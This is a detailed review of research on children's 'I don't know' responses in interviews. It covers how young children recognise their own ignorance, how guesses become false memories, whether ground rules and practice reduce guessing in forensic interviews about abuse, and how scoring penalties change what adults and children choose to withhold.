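One objection is that a small child may hear "Do you know which toy is inside?" as an invitation to name one. Rohwer and colleagues answer this with pilot studies in which 57 children didn't have to reply in words. The children saw a cat and a dog, and then one of the animals went into a toy house unseen. They could send in a fish for the cat, a bone for the dog, or both. They won a star for sending both and lost one for sending only one, yet children below school age still tended to choose one. Misunderstanding the question also can't explain why so many children insisted that they weren't guessing.

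Two experiments from 1989, one by Pillow and one by Ruffman and Olson, are harder to reconcile with these findings. In both, even three-year-olds recognised their ignorance after seeing the possible contents of a container. Rohwer and colleagues suggest that those children kept the possibilities in mind less well, so their situation was more like having seen nothing. This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the fact, and neither of Rohwer and colleagues' own experiments tested it.

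Even toddlers show some awareness of what they don't know. Goupil and colleagues (2016) hid a toy in front of 20-month-olds, who later had to point to where it was. Those allowed to ask a parent for help did so selectively, when they had forgotten the hiding place. Lyons and Ghetti (2011) asked children aged three to five to identify pictures and found that they reported less confidence in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

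Helming, O'Madagain and Tomasello (2024) distinguish between recognising that information is missing and doubting a belief one already holds. A child can do the first without being able to do the second, which helps to reconcile such results with the toy experiments. The toddler studies they review don't show that the children had formed a belief and then questioned it. A child who has seen no toys, or has forgotten where one is, has no answer in mind, whereas a child who has seen two toys thinks of an answer and has to recognise that it isn't good enough. Lyons and Ghetti's results suggest that preschoolers feel some doubt about answers they have already produced, but they may still not treat that doubt as a reason to say that they don't know.

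### Silly questions and missing details

Recognising that a question is silly is probably a different skill from recognising that one never saw a detail. A child can reject "Is a jumper angrier than a tree?" using only general knowledge, because jumpers don't have feelings. To reject "Was the man wearing a watch?", the child has to search their memory of the event, find nothing about a watch, and decide what that means. Perhaps the man had no watch, the child couldn't see his wrist, or the child saw a watch and forgot it.

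The five- to eight-year-olds judged silly questions almost perfectly, while Rohwer's five-year-olds gave correct responses only 35% of the time when they had seen two toys. The size of this gap means little, because these were different children doing very different tasks. But near-perfect recognition of nonsense is poor evidence that a five-year-old witness can tell which details they never saw.

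The toy experiments suggest another reason why yes/no questions produce more unsupported answers than wh- questions. "Was he wearing a watch?" gives a child two possible answers, much as the experimenter did by showing two toys, while "What was he wearing on his wrist?" leaves the child to think of one, as when the experimenter showed no toys. A child under six may therefore answer the yes/no question both because "yes" is easy to say and because having a possible answer in mind feels like knowing.

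Failing to notice that they don't know can't be the main reason older children answer. Rohwer's six-year-olds almost always recognised that they didn't know which of two toys was in the box, yet many children aged six to nine in the story and event studies still answered yes/no questions they had no basis for answering. If noticing were enough, correct "I don't know" responses should rise sharply at about six. In Krähenbühl's experiment, in which questions were asked five times, older children did better on the answerable questions, but the age groups didn't differ reliably on the unanswerable ones. Waterman and colleagues (2004) did find that eight-year-olds gave more correct responses than six-year-olds, so age may help in some interviews.

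The experiments suggest that both explanations are right, but to different degrees at different ages. Before about age six, many children don't recognise that they don't know something when a plausible answer is available. From six onwards, most can recognise it, and their beliefs about the questioner have more influence on whether they say so.

In real investigations, children may also do the reverse and say "I don't know" about something they remember. The Scottish court study reviews interviews with children whose abuse other evidence had confirmed. Those who didn't disclose it left out more, and researchers counted "I don't know" and silence among these omissions. But when Earhart and colleagues (2014) analysed 76 forensic interviews, children who said "I don't know" more often were no less informative overall. Children can use the phrase to avoid a painful subject, but saying it often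 isn't in itself a sign that they are holding back.

### When a guess becomes a memory

A child who knows that an answer is a guess can also forget this later. Ackil and Zaragoza (1998) showed children and college students a film clip, then made them answer questions about things that had never happened in it, so they had to invent answers. A week later, participants in every age group claimed to remember seeing some of what they had invented, and children did so more often than college students.

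The Scottish court study cites later experiments with similar results. Both adults (Gombos, Pezdek and Haymond, 2012) and children (Stolzenberg and Pezdek, 2013) who had to guess in reply to misleading questions tended to assert the incorrect information in later interviews. Repeating an answer is weaker evidence of a false memory than claiming to have seen something, since people may repeat themselves only to be consistent.

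Interviewers rarely force a witness to invent an answer, but voluntary guesses may last even longer in memory than forced ones. Pezdek, Sperry and Owens (2007) asked adults unanswerable questions and told some of them that they could say "I don't know". Those who answered anyway were more likely to remember and repeat their answers later than those who had been forced to answer. Their confidence also grew over time. People who are free to abstain probably answer mainly when a guess seems plausible to them, and a plausible guess is easier to mistake for a memory. The study tested only adults, so it isn't certain that children's voluntary guesses also last longer than forced ones.

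Repeating a question gives a child more chances to settle on a guess. Krähenbühl points out that a child who recognises a question may recall their previous answer instead of the event. In her experiment, children heard each question three times. They gave the same response every time to 56% of the questions, and 28% of those consistent responses were wrong. When children changed a response, they most often did so on the first repeat and kept the new response on the second. An interviewer who takes consistency as a sign of real memory will therefore accept some guesses.

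A later, more careful interview may not undo the effects of misinformation. Erdmann, Volbert and Böhm (2004) studied children aged six to eight who had heard misinformation in repeated interviews. An unfamiliar interviewer then questioned them without making suggestions and challenged the false details. Some children kept reporting events that had never happened, even after the researchers told them the truth.

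## Do instructions and practice get children to say "don't know", and at what cost?

A child's guess can persist after the interview, so interviewers try to prevent guessing before the questions begin, usually with ground rules such as permission to say "I don't know". Many interviewing guidelines had adopted such rules by the 1990s, mostly because researchers had shown how readily children guess. Evidence that the rules reduce guessing came more slowly. Brubacher, Poole and Dickinson (2015), in *The use of ground rules in investigative interviews with children*, found fifteen experiments in which some children heard the "don't know" rule and others didn't. The results range from no effect to large benefits, and in several of the experiments where the rule reduced wrong answers, it also reduced correct ones.

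### Telling children that "I don't know" is allowed

In Waterman and Blades's first experiment, six- and eight-year-olds took part in a classroom event and then answered questions about it. Instructions before the interview led the six-year-olds to say "I don't know" to more of the unanswerable questions, without reducing their correct answers to the answerable ones. The eight-year-olds' responses didn't change.

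But Brubacher and colleagues point out that every child, including those in the comparison group, had permission to say "I don't know", so the experiment didn't test the effect of that permission. The instructed children also heard that the interviewer hadn't been at the event, which should reduce cues about what answer was expected. Waterman and Blades suggested that the eight-year-olds didn't need the reminder.

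In 1996 Mulder and Vrij tested the two instructions separately and together, with children aged four to five and eight to ten. Some heard that they could say "I don't know", some that the interviewer didn't know what had happened, some both and some neither. The instruction about the interviewer reduced wrong answers to misleading questions in both age groups, whether or not the children had also heard the "don't know" instruction. Children who heard both instructions used "I don't know" more selectively than children who heard only one.

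Simply telling young children that they can say "I don't know" has often helped little. In *Forced-choice*, Peterson and Grant (2001) asked preschoolers yes/no questions and questions with two options, and told half of the children that they could say "I don't know". The children almost never said it to the yes/no questions, which was not necessarily a mistake, since each had a correct answer. They said it more often to the two-option questions, a third of which had no correct option, and the younger children did so especially. But the instruction had no effect, even on the two-option questions. Ellis and colleagues (2003) also found no effect when they simply stated the rule to four- and five-year-olds. In Moston's 1987 experiment, children aged six, eight and ten said "I don't know" more often after the instruction, but their accuracy didn't improve.

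Fuller explanations worked better, even with very young children. Nesbitt and Markham (1999) spent twenty minutes showing three- to five-year-olds a fox puppet in situations where it should say "I don't know". The children then watched a video, heard a story containing false information about it, and were reminded of the rule before the questions. They said "I don't know" more often than uninstructed children and gave a higher proportion of correct responses overall. Endres and colleagues (1999) used a single example from the story the children were about to be questioned on. They told the children to say "I don't know" if someone asked how old the grandmother was, because the story didn't mention her age. This helped four-year-olds as well as seven-year-olds.

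So age alone can't explain why the instruction failed with some preschoolers. Brubacher and colleagues attribute the difference to how clearly the researchers explained when and why to say "I don't know". With the grandmother example, the researchers also told children to check whether the story had mentioned the detail, which could help them tell unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

Timing could also account for some of the difference. Endres and colleagues and Nesbitt and Markham questioned children about a story or video on the same day. Peterson and Grant waited a week after a live event, and Ellis and colleagues waited eight to 22 days. Children whose memory is fresh can more easily tell whether a detail was missing or they have forgotten it.

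Warnings about difficult questions also help most when children can already find the flaw. In 1979 Markman read children short accounts that left out something essential. One, about baked Alaska, didn't mention the meringue that keeps the ice cream from melting in the oven. Many children aged eight to eleven remembered the text well but didn't notice the gap. When she warned children that each account had something tricky about it and asked them to find the problem, both eight- and twelve-year-olds improved, but the twelve-year-olds improved more.

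A warning can also make children doubt answers they should keep. Warren and colleagues (1991) told six-year-olds, twelve-year-olds and adults that some questions about a story would be "tricky". All three groups went along with fewer leading questions. But after an interviewer told the six-year-olds they hadn't done well, those who had been warned were also more likely to change their answers to ordinary questions. Interviewers shouldn't give such feedback in a real investigation, but the result suggests that young children may apply a warning to every question, not only the tricky ones.

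### Lost answers and lost corrections

*Don't know responding in young maltreated children* (McWilliams, Williams and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest evidence of a drawback. In two studies, 301 maltreated children aged four to seven watched videos and answered wh- questions about them. Some questions were about details in the video, and others had a false premise, such as what a boy was holding when he held nothing. Some children received instructions, which in the first study included practice at saying "I don't know", and others received none.

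Across the two studies, the "don't know" instructions reduced wrong answers but also reduced accurate ones. On questions about real details, wrong answers fell slightly in the first study, by an amount that could have been chance, and accurate answers didn't fall. In the second study, which had more children, both fell, with effects of similar size. McWilliams and colleagues concluded that the children had become more inclined to say "I don't know" in general. In signal detection terms, the instruction had made the response criterion stricter without improving discrimination.

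The children may have had some sense of which answers were doubtful, rather than abstaining at random, even though the effect sizes were similar. Suppose a child gives 60 accurate answers and 20 wrong ones, and an instruction removes 10 of each. The child loses a sixth of the accurate answers but half of the wrong ones, and risk falls from 25% to about 17%.

The instructions also changed how children answered questions with false premises. Children who received them were less likely to correct the mistake, for example by saying "He wasn't holding anything," and more likely to say "I don't know." Both replies count as abstention, but the interviewer learns that the boy's hands were empty only from the correction. In the second study, the researchers also told some children to correct the interviewer's mistakes, but this didn't restore the corrections.

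Scoboria and Fisico (2013) report a more promising result with adults. Encouraging them to say "don't know" led them to answer fewer unanswerable questions. When the researchers also explained the different things "don't know" can mean, adults more often said that the information had not been there. This explanation may help adults because they can already distinguish between not remembering a detail and remembering that it was absent. Young children may not make that distinction reliably, or may find it easier to tell an adult "I don't know" than "you're wrong".

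McWilliams and colleagues also found that children guessed more on wh- questions about a colour or a number than on wh- questions about other details. In the second study, which matched the content of the questions closely, children were less likely to say "I don't know" when asked about the colour or number of something that hadn't appeared. Without instructions, they also gave more wrong answers to these questions.

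As the researchers expected, the instructions had a smaller effect on colour and number questions, but only because they did more harm on the others, where they reduced accurate corrections. Asking children to promise aloud that they would say "I don't know" didn't help either, although similar promises have made young children less likely to cheat.

Age may explain part of the contrast with Waterman and Blades. The children in the McWilliams studies were five and a half on average, and many children under six don't recognise that they lack information when a plausible answer comes to mind. Instructions can make such children more cautious, but McWilliams and colleagues warn that a child who can't or won't monitor certainty closely may then say "I don't know" indiscriminately. Waterman and Blades's youngest participants were around six and answered questions only a day after an event they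 had taken part in. Maltreatment might also matter, but the McWilliams studies included only maltreated children, so they can't show whether it does. *Color coding, numbering, and "Wh"- questions in child interviews*, Palo Alto University's summary for practitioners, quotes the researchers as reluctant to make strong recommendations because other research supports the instructions for older and non-maltreated children.

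Waterman and Blades's second experiment suggests a way of avoiding the trade-off. They let some children describe the event in their own words before asking specific questions. These children more often said "I don't know" to unanswerable yes/no questions, the kind on which children are most likely to guess. The younger ones also answered more of the answerable questions correctly. Greater caution alone can't explain both changes, because it can't add correct answers. Describing the event probably refreshed the children's memory or helped them tell what they did and didn't remember. Waterman and Blades concluded that cognitive factors matter as well as demand characteristics.

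### Practice with both kinds of question

Interviewers can have the child practise the rule as well as stating it. Saywitz and Moan-Hardie tested an early version of this training in 1994 with seven-year-olds, two weeks after a live event. The training included discussion, demonstrations and feedback, and taught children to tell themselves things like "I won't go along. I'll tell her she's wrong." In the first of two experiments, trained children said "I don't know" more often but also gave fewer correct answers.

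Gee, Gregory and Pipe (1999) found the same problem with children aged nine to thirteen. They asked half the children practice questions such as "Is my middle name Barbara or Jane?" and "What color is your pet dinosaur?" They praised "I don't know" and told the children they could correct the interviewer. In the interview, the trained children made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers. These children were well past the age at which most recognise their own ignorance, so immaturity alone can't explain the lost answers. During practice they had earned praise for not answering, and in the interview they seem to have held back too often.

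Both teams solved this by changing the practice. In a second experiment, Gee and colleagues also encouraged and praised correct answers to ordinary questions. Errors fell again, but correct answers didn't. Saywitz and Moan-Hardie also encouraged children to answer when they understood the question and remembered the information. A child who practises only on unanswerable questions can succeed by saying "I don't know" every time, but when some of the questions have answers, the child has to decide which ones do.

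More thorough training has also taught children to ask for clarification. Saywitz, Snyder and Nathanson (1999) questioned six- and eight-year-olds about a live event in language that was often hard to follow. One group was only told to say when they didn't understand. Another learned why it was bad to answer a question they hadn't understood, practised spotting difficult wording and asking for a rephrasing, and received feedback. The trained group was the most accurate, followed by the group that was only told, and then by children who received neither instruction nor training. Peters and Nunez (1999) gave similar training over three sessions to children from preschool to second grade. In the interview, 91% of the trained children asked for at least one difficult question to be rephrased, compared with 52% of the others. Few investigators could fit in three training sessions before an interview,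 but a lawyer preparing a child for court might have time.

Practice hasn't helped in every experiment. Geddie and colleagues (2001) had three- to six-year-olds practise several rules, and didn't begin the interview until each child could answer a test question on every rule. The training had no effect on the children's reports. Having a different adult conduct the interview may have weakened the training, because a child could reasonably think that the first adult's rules didn't apply to the second. The children also answered 69% of the misleading questions correctly, which left less room for improvement.

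Cordón, Saetermoe and Goodman (2005) told some children aged three to six that the interviewer didn't know what had happened, that some questions might be tricky, and that they could say "I don't know". These children did better than those who heard only one or two of these rules. The researchers gave the other children irrelevant rules, such as "We take turns", to keep the number of rules equal, so the benefit didn't come from hearing more instructions.

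We can't tell how much practice adds by comparing experiments with and without it, because those experiments also differed in other ways. Brubacher and colleagues point out that all the experiments with practice used live events, and in most of them the interview came at least a week later. Researchers who omitted practice more often used videos or stories and questioned children the same day. To test the effect of practice fairly, researchers need to give all the children the same rules and have only some of them practise.

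In *The Effects of Practice on Children's Ability to Apply Ground Rules*, Danby, Brubacher and colleagues (2015) tested the effect of practice on 260 children aged five to nine. Before answering open-ended prompts about a repeated laboratory event, all the children heard three rules, which were to say "I don't know", to say "I don't understand" and to correct the interviewer. Half also practised the rules. Practice increased the use of "I don't know" but had no clear effect on the use of the other two rules, even though children had answered the practice questions for those rules accurately.

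In *Developmental Differences in Children's Learning and Use of Forensic Ground Rules*, Brown, Lewis and colleagues (2019) report that the extra "I don't know" responses didn't make the children's accounts more accurate. The children may have withheld good and bad information alike. Or they may have had few bad guesses to withhold, since being asked to describe what happened gives a child little reason to guess. If so, practice might be more valuable before an interview full of closed questions, a kind of interview that guidelines advise against.

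### Why success in practice may not carry over

Most children can follow the "don't know" rule when an interviewer tests it directly. Dickinson, Brubacher and Poole (2015), in *Children's Performance On Ground Rules Questions*, scored 501 children aged four to twelve on practice questions such as "What is my dog's name?" Few answered every question on every rule correctly, but the rules about telling the truth and not guessing were the easiest. Children who pass such a test may still not follow the rule in the interview.

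Brown and colleagues studied this in 99 children. Forty-four had a mild or moderate intellectual disability, and the other 55 were typically developing and matched to them on mental or chronological age. All took part in a safety event at school, where they learned first aid and put on a bandage. A week later, an interviewer explained the "don't know" rule and asked, "If I ask you what's in my pocket, what would you say?" If a child guessed, the interviewer asked a second question, about what was in the interviewer's bag. The children also practised recognising true statements and correcting the interviewer. After a mainly open-ended interview about the event, they answered sixteen suggestive questions, some of which assumed something false.

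In the table, "don't know" responses include "I can't remember", "I'm not sure" and "I don't understand". Accuracy in the interview is the share of the information a child gave that was correct.

| Group | Average age | Said "don't know" on the first practice question | "Don't know" responses per interview | Accuracy in the interview | Accuracy on suggestive questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate intellectual disability | 9.9 | 50% | 11.1 | 77% | 39% |
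| Typical, same mental age as the moderate group | 5.2 | 64% | 14.1 | 82% | 57% |
| Mild intellectual disability | 9.7 | 78% | 12.0 | 86% | 62% |
| Typical, same mental age as the mild group | 7.1 | 88% | 10.8 | 90% | 63% |
| Typical, same age as the children with disabilities | 10.3 | 96% | 7.4 | 91% | 72% |

The group that did best in practice said "don't know" least often in the interview. They probably remembered more and had less need of the rule, so this isn't evidence that they ignored it. But even after allowing for differences between the groups, a child's score on the "don't know" practice didn't predict how often the child gave "don't know" responses in the interview or on the suggestive questions. Scores on the three rules were also unrelated to one another, so the practice questions don't seem to have measured a single general skill of monitoring one's own knowledge.

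Children with better "don't know" practice scores gave more accurate accounts, but the score no longer predicted accuracy once Brown and colleagues controlled for developmental level. Of the practice scores, only the one for correcting the interviewer still predicted accuracy, and only in the main interview. On the suggestive questions, children who corrected the interviewer more often were more accurate, while those who said "don't know" more often were less accurate. The scoring may have contributed to this lower accuracy. The researchers divided the number of correct responses by all sixteen questions, so a "don't know" that they didn't count as correct lowered a child's score as much as a wrong answer did.

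Brown and colleagues explain the gap between practice and interview through research on transfer of learning, which means applying something learned in one situation to another. Children transfer a lesson more easily when the new problem resembles the examples they practised on and when they have practised on enough examples. Ground-rules practice meets neither condition, because the child typically gets one or two questions about a stranger's pocket, then has to apply the lesson half an hour later to memories of an event. In the interview, the child must remember the rule, notice that a question calls for it, and hold back the first answer that comes to mind. Practice tests only the last of these, because the interviewer has just stated the rule and obviously wants the child to use it.

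The format of the practice questions may make the problem worse. "What's in my pocket?" is a wh- question about something the child could not have seen, so most children will find it easy to admit ignorance. Brown and colleagues note that some may still guess "money". Gee and colleagues' "Barbara or Jane?" is closer to the closed questions that cause more trouble in interviews. Brubacher and colleagues suggest comparing "Is my dog's name Fido?" with "What's my dog's name?", and asking practice questions about a real outing, such as what happened at the soccer park after the child left.

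If dissimilar practice questions are the main obstacle, making them more like the interview questions should help. Lawrence (2021) tested this in *Ground Rules in Forensic Interviews*, a New Zealand thesis. Ninety-three children aged five to twelve took part in a staged event at school and were interviewed two to three weeks later. At the interview, some practised the rules in ways that matched it more or less closely, while a control group received no rules. Unlike Brown and colleagues, Lawrence asked difficult questions throughout the interview to give the children reason to use the rules. The type of practice had no significant effect on how the children used "I don't know", how they corrected the interviewer, or how accurate their accounts were. The study gives the transfer explanation no support, but with only about twenty children in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate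 benefit.

Brown and colleagues propose instead teaching children a broader principle, that they don't have to try to answer every question, but none of these experiments tested this. General principles may transfer more readily than specific phrases. But this one doesn't specify which questions to leave unanswered, so it could make children more cautious without making them better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, as the first version of Gee and colleagues' practice did.

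In the burglary study by Scoboria and colleagues, the training that improved adults' discrimination taught them steps for searching their memory and weighing their confidence. They practised these steps on two questions they could answer, and did not rehearse saying "I don't know". Young children might not manage the same steps, but the result suggests that practising how to check an answer could be more useful than practising the phrase.

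A simpler problem is that children may forget the rule, which reminders address. The National Children's Advocacy Center's bibliography *Administering Interview Instructions in Forensic Interviews of Children* (2023) includes the abstract of a 2022 thesis by Rodriguez Steen on the "I don't understand" rule. Children who received reminders asked for clarification of tricky questions more often than those who didn't. This doesn't show that reminders would improve the use of "I don't know", but giving one takes only a few seconds.

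Practice questions may also help the interviewer interpret a child's answers. Henderson and Lyon (2021) examined 446 interviews about abuse, including 252 in which the child had practised the "I don't understand" rule. A child's reply to the practice question predicted the child's later responses to confusing questions. Older children tended to say that they didn't understand, while younger ones asked the interviewer to repeat the question or said "I don't know". If a child says "I don't know" to the practice question, the interviewer can treat a later "I don't know" as a possible sign of confusion and rephrase the question before concluding that the child lacks the information.

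### What happens in real interviews

Most experiments test children with a cooperative interviewer who has no case to solve. *An Examination of "Don't Know" Responses in Forensic Interviews with Children* (Earhart, La Rooy and colleagues, 2014) looked at 76 interviews about sexual abuse that police officers and social workers conducted in England and Wales between 1994 and 1997. In 38 of them, the interviewer told the child it was acceptable to say "I don't know". The researchers matched each of these with an interview without this instruction, as closely as they could, on the child's age, the severity and frequency of the abuse, and the child's relationship to the suspect.

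Children who had heard the rule said "I don't know", or an equivalent, an average of 7.05 times per interview, compared with 7.08 times for the others. The rule also made no difference to how often they added a guess, as in "I don't know, but I think it was before Christmas".

The instruction may still be useful. The number of "I don't know" responses ranged from none to 33, so with 38 interviews in each group, the data are compatible with a true effect of two or three responses in either direction. The count also combines correct abstention with over-abstention. If the instruction had led children to replace some unnecessary "I don't know" responses with the same number of necessary ones, the total would have stayed the same while the testimony improved. Earhart and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no independent record of what had happened to the children.

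None of these interviewers had the children practise, and many undermined the rule. They rejected nearly 30% of "I don't know" responses, usually by continuing to ask about the same subject and sometimes by criticising the child's response or suggesting an answer. In 69% of those cases the next question was riskier than the first, for example a yes/no question instead of a wh- question. After a rejection, children gave an answer 81% of the time. On these averages, about 23 of every hundred "I don't know" responses were followed by an answer to the next question on the subject.

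Some of those answers may have been true. A closed question can remind a child of something that an open one didn't, and some children may have said "I don't know" at first to avoid a painful subject. But a child who didn't know had just learned that the interviewer wouldn't accept that reply. Interviewers who had given the rule were no more accepting than the others, rejecting 31% of "I don't know" responses compared with 27%. The rule didn't help children stand by those responses either. Children who had heard it answered the follow-up question 85% of the time, compared with 73% for those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Earhart and colleagues suggest that these conflicting messages may explain why the instruction worked in some experiments but not here.

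Interviewing practice has changed since the 1990s, though unevenly. According to the National Children's Advocacy Center, Krähenbühl, Blades and Cherryman (2015) found that interviewers in 51 investigations applied the ground rules inconsistently and didn't make clear how the rules related to the rest of the interview. Fessinger and colleagues (2021) studied 241 American interviews by highly trained interviewers, who routinely explained the rules and had children practise them. Younger children were less accurate on the practice questions. Earhart and colleagues' results may not apply to interviews like these, but Fessinger and colleagues didn't examine how children used the rules after practising them.

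A child who does follow the rules may also seem less convincing in court. In another part of her thesis, Rodriguez Steen had adults act as jurors and judge a child who said "I don't know" or "I don't understand" during an interview about sexual abuse. They viewed the child more positively when the child used the phrase once than when the child used it several times. The children in Earhart and colleagues' interviews gave about seven "don't know" answers each.

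## What happens when a wrong answer costs more than "don't know"?

If a wrong answer loses points and abstaining doesn't, respondents who know the scoring rule can work out how confident they need to be for answering to be worthwhile. They can't work this out from permission to say "I don't know" alone.

### The confidence at which answering pays

Suppose a respondent earns 1 point for a correct answer, loses λ points for a wrong one and gets r points for abstaining. If p is the chance of being right, an answer earns on average

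p × 1 − (1 − p) × λ = p(1 + λ) − λ

Answering pays only when this is more than r, which means when

p > (r + λ) ÷ (1 + λ)

| Penalty for a wrong answer (λ) | Points for abstaining (r) | Answer if p is above | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Always guess |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Answer if more likely right than wrong |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | Answer if at least fairly sure |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Skip only the poorer guesses |

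In the last case a wrong answer loses no points, but the respondent gives up a guaranteed 0.3 points by answering. A reward for abstaining can therefore have the same effect as a penalty for a wrong answer. Scores of 1, 0.75 and 0 for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer set the same threshold for answering as scores of 1, 0 and −3, because subtracting 0.75 from each of the first three and multiplying by 4 gives the second three. The two rules are equivalent for a respondent who only wants the highest average score, though people may mind losing a point more than failing to gain one.

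If a question might be unanswerable, p must account for that. Someone who sees a 40% chance that a question has no answer, and who would be right 70% of the time if it has one, has a p of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. They should abstain if a wrong answer loses a point, but answer if there is no penalty and abstaining earns 0.3. When a question certainly has no answer, p is 0, so any penalty for wrong answers makes abstaining the better choice. With no penalty and no reward for abstaining, a wrong answer to such a question scores the same as an honest "I don't know".

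### How adults decide what to withhold

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, divide the decision to answer into three steps. People first retrieve the best answer they can, which may be a wild guess. They then estimate the probability that it is right, which is called monitoring. Finally, they compare that probability with a response criterion, which depends on the payoffs, and give or withhold the answer.

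According to this model, a penalty can only make people more selective, not improve their memory, so they usually lose some correct answers along with the wrong ones. Koriat and Goldsmith simulated this loss for a person who gets half of all questions right when forced to answer. The person's confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 100% and is accurate, so answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The table shows a slightly simplified version of their calculation.

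| Confidence required | Questions answered | Share of those answers that are right | Correct answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 37.5 |
| 75% | 25% | 87.5% | 22 |
| 90% | 10% | 95% | 9.5 |

The first step, from 0 to 50%, cuts risk by 25 percentage points and loses 12.5 correct answers. The next step cuts risk by half as much and loses more correct answers, because the person is now discarding answers that are more likely right than wrong.

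Koriat and Goldsmith tested the model by giving 71 Israeli students 60 general-knowledge questions. The students first had to answer every question and rate their confidence, then took the same test again with permission to skip. Some won one shekel for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer, while others won one and lost ten. When students had to supply the answers themselves, 47% of their forced answers were right. When they could skip, 76% of the answers they gave were right under the mild penalty and 88% under the harsh one. When they chose among five options, the figures were 64%, 84% and 91%.

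As the model predicts, the harsh penalty also led students to give fewer correct answers. After Koriat and Goldsmith adjusted for a difference in knowledge between the groups, students facing the harsh penalty answered 39% of all questions correctly, compared with 45% under the mild one. Students changed only about 1% of their answers between the two tests, so they improved almost entirely by leaving answers out.

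A single cut-off for each student correctly predicted 92% of their decisions to answer or skip. The estimated cut-offs averaged 0.61 under the mild penalty and 0.84 under the harsh one, while the formula gives 0.5 and 0.91. The students were more cautious under the harsh penalty, but the difference was smaller than the formula recommends. Part of the shortfall under the harsh penalty may have been sensible. Koriat and Goldsmith had promised that nobody would have to pay if they ended up with a loss, so a student who expected to finish below zero had nothing to lose by guessing. On average, students under the harsh penalty gave roughly 24 right answers and three wrong ones, for a small net loss.

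### When confidence is misleading

In a second experiment, 30 students answered questions that included 30 ordinary ones and 30 that tend to bring a wrong answer to mind. For example, many people confidently say that the capital of Australia is Sydney instead of Canberra. A wrong answer cost as much as a right one earned, so students needed to be right at least half the time to avoid losing money.

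Permission to skip raised the share of right answers from 28% to 75% on the ordinary questions, but only from 12% to 21% on the deceptive ones. The students' estimated confidence cut-offs for answering were similar for both kinds of question, so the difference wasn't due to recklessness. They relied on their confidence to decide what to answer, but on the deceptive questions it was almost unrelated to whether they were right. They would have earned more by skipping all of those questions.

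The deceptive questions were also harder, which could have explained the result. So Koriat and Goldsmith put together a comparison set of ordinary and very difficult questions, on which students got 11% right when forced to answer. When students were allowed to skip questions, 63% of the answers they gave were right. Difficulty can't explain the failure on the deceptive questions, because students did well on hard questions when they could tell that they didn't know the answer.

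### Children playing for points

In *The Credibility of Children's Testimony*, Koriat, Goldsmith and colleagues (2001) turned a memory test into a game. In the first experiment, 160 children in two age groups, seven to nine and ten to twelve, watched a five-minute slide show about a family whose cat climbs an electricity pole just before a picnic. They then answered 30 questions, either in their own words or by choosing among five options.

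Half of the children had to answer every question. The others could skip questions. They won a point for each right answer, lost one for each wrong answer, and would get a prize that depended on their points. The experimenter made sure they understood the rules by asking, for example, how many points someone would win with four right answers and four wrong ones.

Letting children skip questions lowered risk, the share of given answers that were wrong, from 32% to 19%. It also lowered the share of all questions they answered correctly by five percentage points. When the children who could skip were then made to answer the questions they had skipped, they got only 24% right, compared with about 80% of those they had chosen to answer. On average, each child had withheld about five wrong answers and two right ones. Even the younger children clearly had some skill at choosing which questions to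 skip.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the points, because the children who could skip were also told to consider skipping when unsure, while the others were told they must guess. A second experiment gives a better test. Koriat and colleagues let 80 more children from the same school skip questions, but this time a single wrong answer wiped out all of a child's winnings. The share of given answers that were right rose from 81% to 88%, while the share of all questions answered correctly again fell by about five percentage points.

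Under the harsher rule, children score best by being extremely cautious. Suppose a child has already decided to give n answers, and the chance that all of them are right is Q. Those answers earn n × Q points on average. Adding another answer with chance p of being right changes the average to (n + 1) × Q × p, which is an improvement only if p is above n ÷ (n + 1). The first answer risks nothing, but the tenth needs 90% confidence and the twentieth needs 95%. The children gave about 20 answers each, and only 20 of the 80 children made no mistakes, so three-quarters of them won nothing.

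In a third experiment, 51 of the children who had been allowed to skip questions in the first returned a year later and were asked the same questions without seeing the slides again. They played first with the one-point penalty, then had to answer every question, and then played with the harsher rule. When they had to answer every question, they got 38% right. When they could skip, 50% of the answers they gave were right under the one-point penalty and 65% under the harsher rule, but they correctly answered only 28% and 17% of all the questions.

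The children also gave their best guess to the questions they had skipped, so we can estimate how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. In the table, a withheld right answer counts as over-abstention and a withheld wrong answer as correct abstention, and d′ is calculated from the study's averages.

| Test | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day, lose one point | 9% | 52% | 1.4 |
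| Same day, lose everything | 16% | 70% | 1.5 |
| One year later, lose one point | 25% | 52% | 0.7 |
| One year later, lose everything | 56% | 83% | 0.8 |

The harsher rule made children withhold more of both kinds of answer and left d′ almost unchanged, while a year of forgetting roughly halved d′. These figures are rough because they combine children of different ages and both question formats, but they suggest that the penalty changed the children's response criterion and did little to improve their discrimination. After a year, the harsher rule led children to withhold more than half of the right answers they could have given.

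Koriat and Goldsmith doubted that signal detection theory could properly describe people who are free to skip questions, because its usual form doesn't separate what someone remembers from how well they judge their own answers. *No Special K!* (2007) answers this objection by also collecting best guesses to the skipped questions, and presents signal detection as a workable alternative to Koriat and Goldsmith's framework. Its two experiments used questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, and deducted either a quarter of a point or four points for each wrong answer.

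### Does age limit what incentives can do?

Koriat and colleagues found that the harsher rule improved both age groups' answers, on the same day and a year later. The older children's answers were more reliable under every rule. Under the harsher rule on the same day, 91% of their answers were right, compared with 84% of the younger children's. Ackerman and Koriat (2011) likewise say that older children and adults control what they report from memory more efficiently than young children do.

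Koriat and colleagues suggest that younger children were more willing to answer when unsure. The clearest support comes from the test a year later, when older children under the one-point penalty withheld 3.9 right answers on average and younger children withheld 1.9, although the older children remembered only slightly more. Fewer than half of the younger children's answers were right, so on average they lost points by answering. Younger children may also have been worse at judging whether they were right, but the researchers didn't ask children how confident they were.

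All the children in these experiments were at least seven. Incentives may not work before school age, because a penalty for guessing does little for a child who doesn't realise that they are guessing. In the pilot games by Rohwer and colleagues, younger children tended to guess which animal was in the toy house even though they lost a star for guessing.

All 30 questions about the slide show also had correct answers. The results therefore show that children can withhold memories they doubt, but not that points would stop them from answering a question about something that never happened. Children might handle such questions better if nothing comes to mind, or worse if the question itself suggests an answer.

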